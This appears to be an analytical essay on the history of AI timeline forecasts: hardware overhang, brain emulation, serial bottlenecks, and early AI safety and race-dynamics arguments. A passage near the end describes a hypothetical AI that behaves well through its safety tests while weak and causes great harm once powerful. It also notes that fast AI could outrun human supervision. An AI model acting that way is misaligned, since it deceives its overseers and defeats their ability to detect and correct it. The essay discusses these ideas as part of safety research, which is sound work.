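These are all dates for affordable hardware, on the assumption that someone will have scanned a brain and turned the scan into a working model. The workshop's participants thought the scan would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, and a complete map at about that resolution would fill a billion terabytes. Because most microscopes can image only small volumes, technicians would have to cut the brain into pieces and match up the severed nerve fibres across every cut. A scan also shows structure rather than activity, so researchers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from what it looks like.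 Sandberg and Bostrom said this last problem needed a research push but didn't estimate how long it would take. They expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles.

The plan also depends on an assumption they called scale separation, which is that there is some level of detail below which everything can be ignored, just as a programmer can work out what a computer will do without following the electrons in its circuits. They acknowledged that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. They hoped that emulating small animals would help test this, and in 2008 they saw no obstacle to trying it with an invertebrate.

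A forecast of superhuman AI also depends on what an emulation would lead to. Chalmers pointed out that making an already accurate emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Researchers would have to modify the emulated brain or use it to help develop another kind of AI. Bostrom thought that an emulation on a fast computer would already be a weak form of superintelligence, since it would do everything the original person could do, only faster. But a mind that thinks a hundred times faster than one person is not obviously "much smarter", as his own definition requires.

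### The argument from evolution

Moravec and Chalmers also argued that AI must be achievable because evolution has already produced intelligence. Moravec compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people flew. Chalmers's two premises were that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, people can probably do it before long. Engineers ought to be faster than evolution because they can plan, whereas evolution had no foresight.

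The argument dates the software only very loosely. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries, so even fully accepting the argument gives no reason to prefer 2030 to 2200. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined whether it supports even that loose a forecast. They distinguished two readings. On one, the success of evolution's blind search suggests that the problem cannot be extremely hard, so clever engineers will solve it somehow. On the other, engineers could repeat the search by running an evolutionary program on a fast enough computer.

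Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10^25 living neurons at any time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. They calculated that simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron models are. The lower figure seems about a thousand times too low. Their simplest models use roughly one operation per second for each neuron, so running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time would take about 10^34 FLOP/s.

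The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s would take about a century, and reaching 10^34 about 120 years. Engineers could certainly search more efficiently than evolution did, since natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence and much of it acted on traits like immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom said that, for all anyone knew, this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so this version doesn't give a usable date either.

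Their main objection applies to both versions. If intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence appeared on nearly every such planet. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody exists on the other planets to notice that intelligence failed to evolve there. If a forecaster starts with even odds that intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, and both hypotheses guarantee that anyone who asks will find that it evolved on their own planet, then finding this leaves the odds even.

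Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if they were a random sample from everyone who exists. Before they learn anything else, heads and tails remain equally likely. Adding the self-indication assumption, that a person's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers, makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

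The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom noted that some people will object to drawing such a confident conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Without the self-indication assumption, the argument needs evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

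Animals outside the human line provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Humans could only ask the question if their own ancestors had become intelligent, but that didn't require octopuses, crows or elephants to become clever too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. That makes it less likely that the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals depended on extraordinary luck. Nervous systems themselves could still have been a fluke, and so could the step from a crow's abilities to a person's.

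The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Robin Hanson and the physicist Brandon Carter modelled evolution as a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. On the rare planets that complete *n* such steps, the chance of finishing by a given time grows with the *n*th power of that time. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion of those remain, with seven hard steps only (4.4 / 5.5)^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With many more steps, our early arrival would be very surprising. The model also implies that probably no more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split.

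Both findings make it less plausible that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, at least after nervous systems appeared. This supports the case that human-level AI is achievable, but it doesn't show how many years of research it would take.

### Counting the years without AI

AI researchers' track record is a different kind of evidence. In a 2012 survey of forecasting methods, Muehlhauser and Salamon compared the search for AI to tossing a coin once a year, where heads means that AI arrives. They counted 56 tosses since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and all of them had come up tails. If the chance of AI had been 10% every year, the probability of 56 tails in a row would be 0.9^56, or about 0.3%.

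The same calculation for lower chances gives very different results:

| Chance of AI each year | Probability of 56 years without it | Median wait from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 7 years |
| 5% | 6% | 14 years |
| 2% | 32% | 34 years |
| 1% | 57% | 69 years |

Someone who in 1956 thought AI equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of arriving each year should have favoured 1% by about 200 to 1 in 2012, because it had still not arrived. Those 56 years are therefore strong evidence against forecasts that AI would arrive within a decade of 1956, but very weak evidence against forecasts that it would take most of a century.

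A forecast from this model also depends on what the forecaster believed about the yearly chance of success before the first attempt. Suppose they considered every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 56 years of failure, the probability of still having no AI after another *m* years is 57 / (57 + *m*). That makes the chance of AI in the next year about 1.7%, and the median arrival date 57 years later, in 2069. Under this starting assumption, the median remaining wait is always about as long as the field has already waited. A different starting assumption would give a different date, so the result should not be taken too seriously.

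The more serious weakness is the assumption that every toss has the same chance of landing heads. There were many more AI researchers in 2012 than in 1956, and they had vastly more computing power. If Bostrom was right that the early machines were far too weak, most of the tosses could not have landed heads and should not count. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, which leaves only seven tosses by 2012. Even with a 10% chance of success each year, seven failures in a row have a probability of 48%, so they provide almost no evidence. On Bostrom's higher estimate, no supercomputer was powerful enough until 2018, so no tosses by 2012 would count.

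How much past failures to build human-level AI should affect a forecast depends on what caused them. Someone who thinks researchers lacked the right ideas should count most of the years of failure as evidence that the software is hard to develop, because people could have had those ideas while working on slow machines. Someone who thinks the hardware was too slow can disregard nearly all of those years, but should start counting once fast enough hardware arrives. Each year after that without human-level AI makes it less likely that the software will follow quickly.

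### Critics and second thoughts

Some critics doubted that software improves with hardware at all. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that large programs often waste much of what faster machines provide. Doubling a problem's size usually makes it take much more than twice as long to solve. If the time grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about 32 times larger. If each additional item doubles the time, it can handle just ten more items.

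Lanier also criticised colleagues who expected a neural network to grow until it had a flash of insight and rewrote its own operating system. In the same essay, he argued that the slow-changing layers of a system, such as the operating system beneath the applications, usually determine what the whole can do. He later suggested in Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything?* that Moore's law applies to things with simple connections to their surroundings, such as memory chips, but not to things with complicated ones, such as most software.

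The point about scaling is sound for many algorithms, but it does not show how hard AI is. It concerns how long a computer takes to solve a problem with a given method, and programmers can change the method. A mind also does not have to solve every problem exactly. Lanier's objection is stronger against the claim that faster hardware will be enough by itself, which is how Moravec's argument sometimes reads.

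According to Chalmers, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was sceptical of both extrapolating from hardware and forecasts measured in decades. Chalmers shared some of those doubts. He noted that pioneers of direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution had all made optimistic predictions that failed. Many of these predictions had not been obviously unreasonable at the time, so he thought later forecasters had reason to revise their own expectations. He thought direct programming was unlikely to succeed but did not rule out the other two.

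Several of the forecasters came to share the critics' concern. Ten years after writing his 1993 essay, Vinge added comments that appear in the edition titled *Technological Singularity* (1993). He still considered 2005 to 2030 a reasonable range, but said his original discussion had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware and never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind. He summed this up in a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that were true, each doubling of computing power would add the same amount to what software can do, and exponential growth in hardware would bring only linear progress.

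In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge listed three signs that would show software was holding back progress: large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would become too weak to support radical hardware research. The last sign undermines the usual assumption that hardware will keep improving whatever happens to software, because engineers need software to design chips. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge described a future in which the hardware trends level out too. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

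Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who helped found the Singularity Institute, extrapolated hardware trends in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021. Chalmers reports that by 2010 the article was labelled "obsolete" and Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate or the argument behind it. Bostrom kept his argument but clarified in 2008 that he thought superintelligence was less likely than not to arrive by 2033. When he made that clarification, supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power for almost three years.

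## Why late software could mean sudden change

Shulman and Sandberg argued at a 2010 conference on computing and philosophy in Munich that AI would bring more abrupt change if it arrived late than if it arrived early. Sandberg summarised the argument in *Why early singularities are softer*. If they are right, a forecaster who is pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive later and leave less time to adjust.

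### Does faster hardware make better AI?

Shulman and Sandberg spent much of the talk on whether faster hardware had improved AI in practice. In many fields they found a weak but not negligible link. Faster machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use bigger datasets and search for new algorithms by simulated evolution. The growth of computing had also helped indirectly by drawing more clever people into computer science. But better software often produced bigger jumps in performance than better hardware did.

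Software can improve faster than hardware. *Computing Overhang*, a glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong, cites a benchmark production-planning problem from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Computers became 43 million times faster at solving it between 1988 and 2003, so a calculation that took a minute in 2003 would have taken 82 years in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000, which means that hardware doubled in speed every eighteen months and algorithms doubled in efficiency about once a year. This is a single, precisely defined problem, so it is a poor guide to how fast software was approaching general intelligence.

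The Go program AlphaGo Zero came after the paper, but it helps separate the contribution of computation from that of new ideas. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives its Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength. When the program's neural network chose moves without looking ahead, it rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. When the program consulted the network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations, its rating rose to 5,185. The extra computation took it far above the best human players, who rate in the low 3,000s. New ideas also mattered. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, which had trained for months with older methods.

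Shulman and Sandberg treat hardware as a poor way to get human-level AI but a very good way to multiply its effects afterwards. The Go example suggests that these two claims are compatible. Search added over 2,000 rating points once the program had a network good enough to guide it, but a bigger computer could not have supplied that network by itself.

### Serial bottlenecks

Hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. Shulman and Sandberg suggested that the cause was serial bottlenecks, which are limits on research speed that arise because some steps must follow one another. AI needs new algorithms, and in their view researchers were not inventing these much faster than in the past. The necessary insights are rare, and researchers have to see the result of one experiment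 before they know what to try next. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten years, even though the total labour is the same.

Suppose human-level AI requires ten experiments, each taking a year and depending on the result of the one before. A larger field could try more variants each year and waste less time on dead ends, but it could not finish in under ten years. If most AI research is like this, progress will be slow and intermittent, and extra money or faster chips won't help much.

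The evidence for this explanation is thin. We would also expect a twentyfold increase in people to bring no comparable increase in results if the problems had become harder and each new idea took more work than the last. The difference matters because more researchers can overcome harder problems but can't shorten a chain of steps. Most people in computer science don't work on AI anyway. There is also no unit of intelligence for checking whether progress matched a billionfold gain in hardware. If what programs can do grows with the logarithm of computing power, as in Vinge's half-joking counterpoint to Moore's law, a billionfold gain amounts to only thirty equal steps.

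The rest of Shulman and Sandberg's argument requires only that hardware be good enough long before software is, whatever the reason for the delay.

### Early and late arrival

More hardware makes an AI more effective, because its owners can run it faster, run a more powerful version or run more copies. How much they can do this at the start depends on how much spare hardware they have.

If the software comes early, developers will know how to build human-level AI before they have enough computing power to run it. They will build it as soon as the largest projects have enough, on future equivalents of Google's servers or IBM's Sequoia supercomputer, and it will take up nearly all of that hardware. Because its owners can add copies only as they get more or better machines, Shulman and Sandberg expected an intelligence explosion to begin at about the pace of Moore's law.

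If the software comes late, the hardware has passed the requirement years before. The owners can run many copies, or much faster ones, almost immediately. The size of the jump depends on the length of the delay:

hardware available / hardware needed = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If hardware power doubles every 18 months and the software arrives 15 years late, the available computing power will be about 1,000 (2^10) times what the software needs. The table compares this with software that is ready on time, assuming that the project's budget stays the same and its software doesn't improve further.

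| Years since the hardware was first good enough | Copies if the software was ready in year 0 | Copies if the software arrives in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 9 | 64 | 0 |
| 12 | 256 | 0 |
| 15 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

By year 15 the number of copies is the same in both cases. Late software removes the fifteen years in which people could have got used to one copy, then four, then sixteen, though it doesn't produce more AI at any date than early software would have.

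The owners could also use the spare hardware to speed up a single copy, if they can spread its work over many chips. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. That would ease some serial bottlenecks that extra copies would not, although the AI would still have to wait for experiments it can't speed up.

Spare computing power of this kind is a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI would be very expensive and stay rare for a while. LessWrong instead applies "computing overhang" to cases where new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than old ones. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that the author's friends gave several definitions, and proposes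 another, which is how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. I use AI Impacts' definition because it is closest to Sandberg's.

Whole brain emulation can also produce an overhang. If scanning and computing power are ready but neuroscientists still don't know how to turn a scan into a working model, hardware will keep improving while they work it out. Sandberg hoped that emulation might arrive early enough to avoid a sudden jump, but he accepted that it could be delayed in this way.

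### When a late transition could still be gradual

*Why early singularities are softer* concludes that a late but smooth singularity is hard to defend. This claim is too strong, because the size of the jump depends on how long software lags behind hardware, not on the date. Human-level AI could arrive late because it needs much more computing power than Moravec or Bostrom thought. If fast enough machines take until 2080 to build and the software is ready by then, there is no overhang. The conclusion follows only for forecasters who expect sufficient hardware to be cheap within a few decades, which includes everyone who makes the hardware argument.

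Hardware might also stop improving. Suppose it doubles in power every 18 months for five years after it becomes good enough, and then stalls. If the software arrives in year 15, the available hardware will be only ten times as powerful as it needs, instead of 1,000 times. A long delay makes a stall more likely, because people have less reason to buy faster machines if they lack software that can use them. For this reason, Vinge listed weak demand for hardware among his signs of a software problem.

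The recent growth in AI hardware is weak evidence about how large an overhang would build up during a long wait for software. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. But companies bought those chips because they had software that could use them. If deep learning had failed, they would have had little reason to fill data centres with AI chips, and a later breakthrough would have had to run on hardware bought for games, science and web search.

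Abundant hardware could also shorten the wait. With more computing power, researchers can run more experiments, train larger models and use crude methods that would once have been too slow. Suppose that in the example above, researchers need 15 years to find the ideas for an efficient program. They can have a cruder program ready in five years, but it needs 32 times as much computing power. Hardware grows 32-fold in seven and a half years, so human-level AI arrives then, with just enough computing power to run it. When the efficient program arrives in year 15, it still multiplies the number of copies by 32, but people have already lived with human-level AI for more than seven years.

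AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar point about another argument for sudden change, which is that a little more "brain size" might make an AI far more capable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means roughly human-level AI.) If adding hardware improved AI so easily, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they reached human level. I think this is the best reason to doubt that software could lag fifteen years behind hardware without anyone finding a way to use the spare computing power. It is less convincing if the missing piece is an idea that no amount of computing power can replace, which is what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind.

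### Is the last step a large one?

Even if there is an overhang, running a thousand copies of a new AI will change little if a thousand copies of something nearly as good were running the day before. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player. Its developer can copy it onto millions of computers at once, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player, so nothing dramatic happens. Nearly every product takes much more work to develop than to copy, yet technologies rarely jump more than about ten years ahead of their previous trend in a single advance, and AI Impacts had verified only around five such cases. It concluded that making many copies can amplify a jump in what software can do, but can't create one.

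Shulman and Sandberg could reply that there may be no slightly worse version. If human-level AI depends on one last insight, programs without it might be nearly useless however many computers they run on, while the first program with it could use all of them. Sandberg described the dangerous case similarly, as one where insights and experiments finally come together after a long run of disappointing results. If progress instead comes from many small improvements, each version will be using most of the available hardware before the next one appears.

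The argument works only if software arrives late and suddenly. Shulman and Sandberg's serial bottlenecks explain why it would be late, but a chain of ten experiments could produce a useful product after each step. That depends on how well a program works without some of the necessary ideas. The history of AI since their paper supports AI Impacts on this point, because companies have sold a long series of useful systems that fall short of human level.

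### Why an early transition could be abrupt

Early AI may not lead to gradual change, because software can keep improving after it arrives. The prediction of gradual change assumes that only hardware can grow from then on. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a project that at first has only enough hardware to run one copy of an AI could run about 1,000 copies for the same money after a little over three years. If only hardware improved, doubling every 18 months, this would take fifteen years. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips and lower prices, so the gain from software is smaller than these figures suggest, but software would have to improve only 1.6-fold a year to match that rate of hardware growth.

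AI might also speed up these improvements by doing the research itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could plausibly produce faster and faster progress even if hardware stayed fixed. If so, an early transition could still become very fast even though it would begin with little spare hardware.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a web supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this might happen. An AI that at first needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand much faster AIs could follow soon afterwards. As evidence that there is room for such gains, the page compares a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses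 about as much as a large light bulb. The gap is smaller than this comparison suggests, because one data centre can run many copies of a model at once. Still, the first human-level AI seems unlikely to be close to maximum efficiency, since its developers will have had no earlier one to improve on.

### Training leaves room for many copies

Shulman and Sandberg assumed that if the software came early, the first human-level AI would leave little spare hardware. That assumption is wrong for AI made by training a large neural network, even if the software arrives exactly on time, because training takes far more computing power than running one copy.

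Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. In training, backpropagation takes about 4N more per token. Training on all D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, whereas a finished model takes only about 2N to generate a token.

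If a cluster of chips completes the training in T seconds, it performs 6ND/T operations a second. Suppose its owners then use the whole cluster to run the model, and the chips work as efficiently as they did in training:

tokens per second = (6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on one, so in the time it took to train a model, the same cluster can generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes more compute to run but also needed a faster cluster to train in the same time.

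Suppose D is 1.5 × 10^13 tokens and training takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster can then generate about 5.2 million tokens a second, enough to run roughly half a million copies at 10 tokens a second each. At that rate, each copy produces words about three times as fast as people talk. The hardware for all these copies is available on the day training ends. In Shulman and Sandberg's picture, reaching half a million times the necessary hardware would take 19 doublings, or a delay of more than 28 years.

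Other estimates are higher. Forethought cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the number of copies in the millions. The 2024 forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* also estimates millions of copies for a human-level language model. The difference may come mostly from the assumed speed of each copy, since the cluster in the example could run 1.7 million copies at three tokens a second each.

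The number of copies would grow if developers trained larger models in the usual way. Forethought notes that the most efficient way to use ten times as much training computation is to increase both the parameters and the data about threefold. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore means ten times as much data, and ten times as many copies if training still takes 100 days. Developers may not find that much good text, which would limit the number of copies.

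In practice, chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. If they performed operations a fifth as fast, the cluster would run about 100,000 copies instead of 500,000. Newer chips have been narrowing this gap. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

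How long the model has to think makes a larger difference. Many recent systems write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can take many more tokens. Forethought calculates that if developers reach a new level of ability by using 100 times as much computation per task, they can run only 1% as many tasks at once. In the example, half a million copies would become the equivalent of about 5,000. The first human-level AI might even cost more than the people it could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study it before it spread. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from an AI policy research group, also predicts fewer copies and a more expensive first system.

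This delay may not last long. At the rates Epoch AI reports, a hundredfold extra cost would disappear in eight months to a little over two years. Developers can also train a new model to directly give the answers that an older one reached through long reasoning. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its network learned to predict the moves that its search would choose, and eventually played at a professional level without any search. If this works for general reasoning, most of the extra computation goes into training, and developers can run many copies of the finished model cheaply.

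AI Impacts considered the gap between training and running as a separate argument for sudden change, and gave the same answer as before. When developers switch the cluster to the new model, they are replacing somewhat worse software. Today's AI chips are already in use. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so a new model has to take computing power from models that people already use.

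Those models are already numerous. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the computing hardware produced over the following two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on the most capable models of the time. If a human-level model cost about the same to run, its owners could install it on that hardware within weeks. Few people would notice the switch if the agents it replaced were already doing most of the same work. But if those agents had all been failing at something essential, such as carrying out a research project from start to finish, the world could gain millions of capable researchers at once, even though the hardware and the software had arrived together.

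## How the forecasts shaped early arguments about AI safety

By 2010 a small group of researchers, most of them at the Singularity Institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted work to begin on AI safety, the study of how to build powerful AI without causing a disaster. They argued for starting even though they didn't know when such AI would arrive, and they based much of their thinking about what to do on the possibility that the software would arrive late and all at once.

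### Acting without a date

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in their 2012 paper that uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive is not a "get out of prediction free" card. People must decide whether to fund safety research without waiting for better forecasts, and declining to fund it suggests that they don't think AI is near. Muehlhauser had asked for comments on LessWrong in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, and a reader there proposed almost the wording that he and Salamon printed.

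Suppose a research programme would be worth twenty times its cost if human-level AI arrived within twenty years, and nothing otherwise. Funding it makes sense if the chance of arrival by then is above 5%. A donor who turns it down because nobody can predict when AI will arrive is acting as if the chance were below 5%, which is a fairly confident forecast.

A donor may decline to fund the programme for reasons other than when they expect AI to arrive. They could expect it in fifteen years but think nobody can do useful safety research before seeing what the AI looks like. For that donor, the programme is worth much less than twenty times its cost even if AI comes soon.

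Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil because he thought dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and nobody could do anything productive about it yet. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, which might be pressing in a few centuries if people have colonised the planet by then, but which nobody can work on productively now.

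Ng thought human-level AI was distant because its software would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". Translation programs had already been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. This was good evidence that the methods of 2015 learned inefficiently, but poor evidence that human-level AI was centuries away, because the missing ideas could take two years or two hundred to find. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and first used it for translation.

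The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), answered that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy was the wrong one. Companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI, which Russell compared to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replies similarly to Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond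 the foreseeable horizon.

The asteroid comparison slightly overstates the value of early work, because astronomers know what an asteroid is and how it moves, whereas safety researchers in 2010 were preparing for a machine whose design nobody knew. Robin Hanson made this point in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that those people would know almost nothing useful, and that founding a field of study for the purpose would be absurd. He accepted that AI would deserve a lot of effort at some point, but argued that people who wait will know more and have more resources. On this view, anyone who wants to build up a field now needs an argument that it will be ready roughly when people need it, and not a factor of ten too early.

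Hanson also expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. In a 2011 abstract on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong gave a reason to doubt this. An AI with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and defend itself, but while it is weak, it may do best by cooperating. It could therefore behave well throughout its safety tests and cause great harm once it became powerful. If so, the most important failure might leave few signs in the systems people can safely study.

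In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord considered which kinds of work should come early. He agreed with much of the case for waiting. Someone who spends a decade on a specific safety problem may later find that it was the wrong problem, or that other people would have solved it anyway, a difficulty Ord called nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work in later decades, and choosing a better direction is also more useful the sooner it happens. Such work might be ten times as valuable if done early.

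Ord was less sure about another point, that safety research may face the same serial bottlenecks that Shulman and Sandberg blamed for slow progress in AI. If it does, adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. But the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

Ord's advice in 2014 assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His more recent *Broad Timelines* argues that the evidence is too thin for anyone to be sure of a date, and that people who want the transition to go well should plan a portfolio of work with that in mind. This fits his earlier reasoning. Specific research does the most good if AI comes soon, and recruitment does more if it comes late, so a community that doesn't know the date has reason to do both, and less reason to settle the date before acting. Hanson's position is harder to fit into such a portfolio, because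 he expected human-level AI to take at least a century. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, thought this explained much of his disagreement with people worried about AI risk.

### Sudden arrival and the race to be first

Sandberg's argument about late software led him to warn, in *Why early singularities are softer*, that most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough and developers would have little time to make their AI docile. The first project to succeed would also gain a large advantage, so every project would be tempted to compromise on safety.

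Shulman had been studying the advantage of moving first. Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down, and others had replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, just as competition had weakened efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how controlling AI differs from controlling nuclear weapons, and Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison in their abstract.

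Shulman and Armstrong worried more about an intelligence explosion than about automated weapons, because an explosion speeds up the development of everything else. A country that falls slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if a country's AI makes research twenty times faster, a six-month lead gives it ten years' worth of ordinary progress before its rival's explosion begins. They thought a leader many technological generations ahead was much more likely to be able to safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than a leader one generation ahead. Leads of six months or more have happened with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with extensive espionage.

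Researchers disagree about whether any lead would be enough. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives reasons to think that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that disabled most of its missiles could still leave dozens of warheads. A lead could also be shorter if the software comes late, when computing power is already plentiful everywhere. A rival would then need only the missing idea, which is much easier to steal than a uranium enrichment plant.

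Shulman and Armstrong saw the danger of an accident during development as a second difference from nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project's physicists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that this was extremely improbable. The project is therefore little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a serious risk of catastrophe. With AI, everyone would share the risk of an accident, while the winner would keep most of the benefit. More computing power would let a project run its AI faster or in more copies, but people could not supervise it closely at that speed. The countries most optimistic about the risk would be the most willing to accept weaker supervision, and so the most likely to lead.

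*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of *n* teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

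Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting someone else win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

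*s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

The same reasoning gives the risk when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, the probabilities of disaster are:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

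In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race to build AI becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, more enmity between them, and, surprisingly, more knowledge of where each team stands. The researchers thought real AI projects in 2013 were close to the model's case of total ignorance, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. In this model, uncertainty about the software therefore reduces the risk, and a reliable forecast that showed each team where it stood would increase it.

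The percentages mean little, because they follow from an arbitrary choice of *μ*. The model also assumes that teams know how dangerous their own AI is, whereas Shulman and Armstrong expected optimistic teams to pull ahead. Its most important assumption is that coming first matters a great deal, so the argument that a race would be dangerous depends heavily on AI arriving in a sudden jump. If AI arrives gradually and the second team is only slightly worse off than the first, enmity is low and the teams can be careful without losing much.

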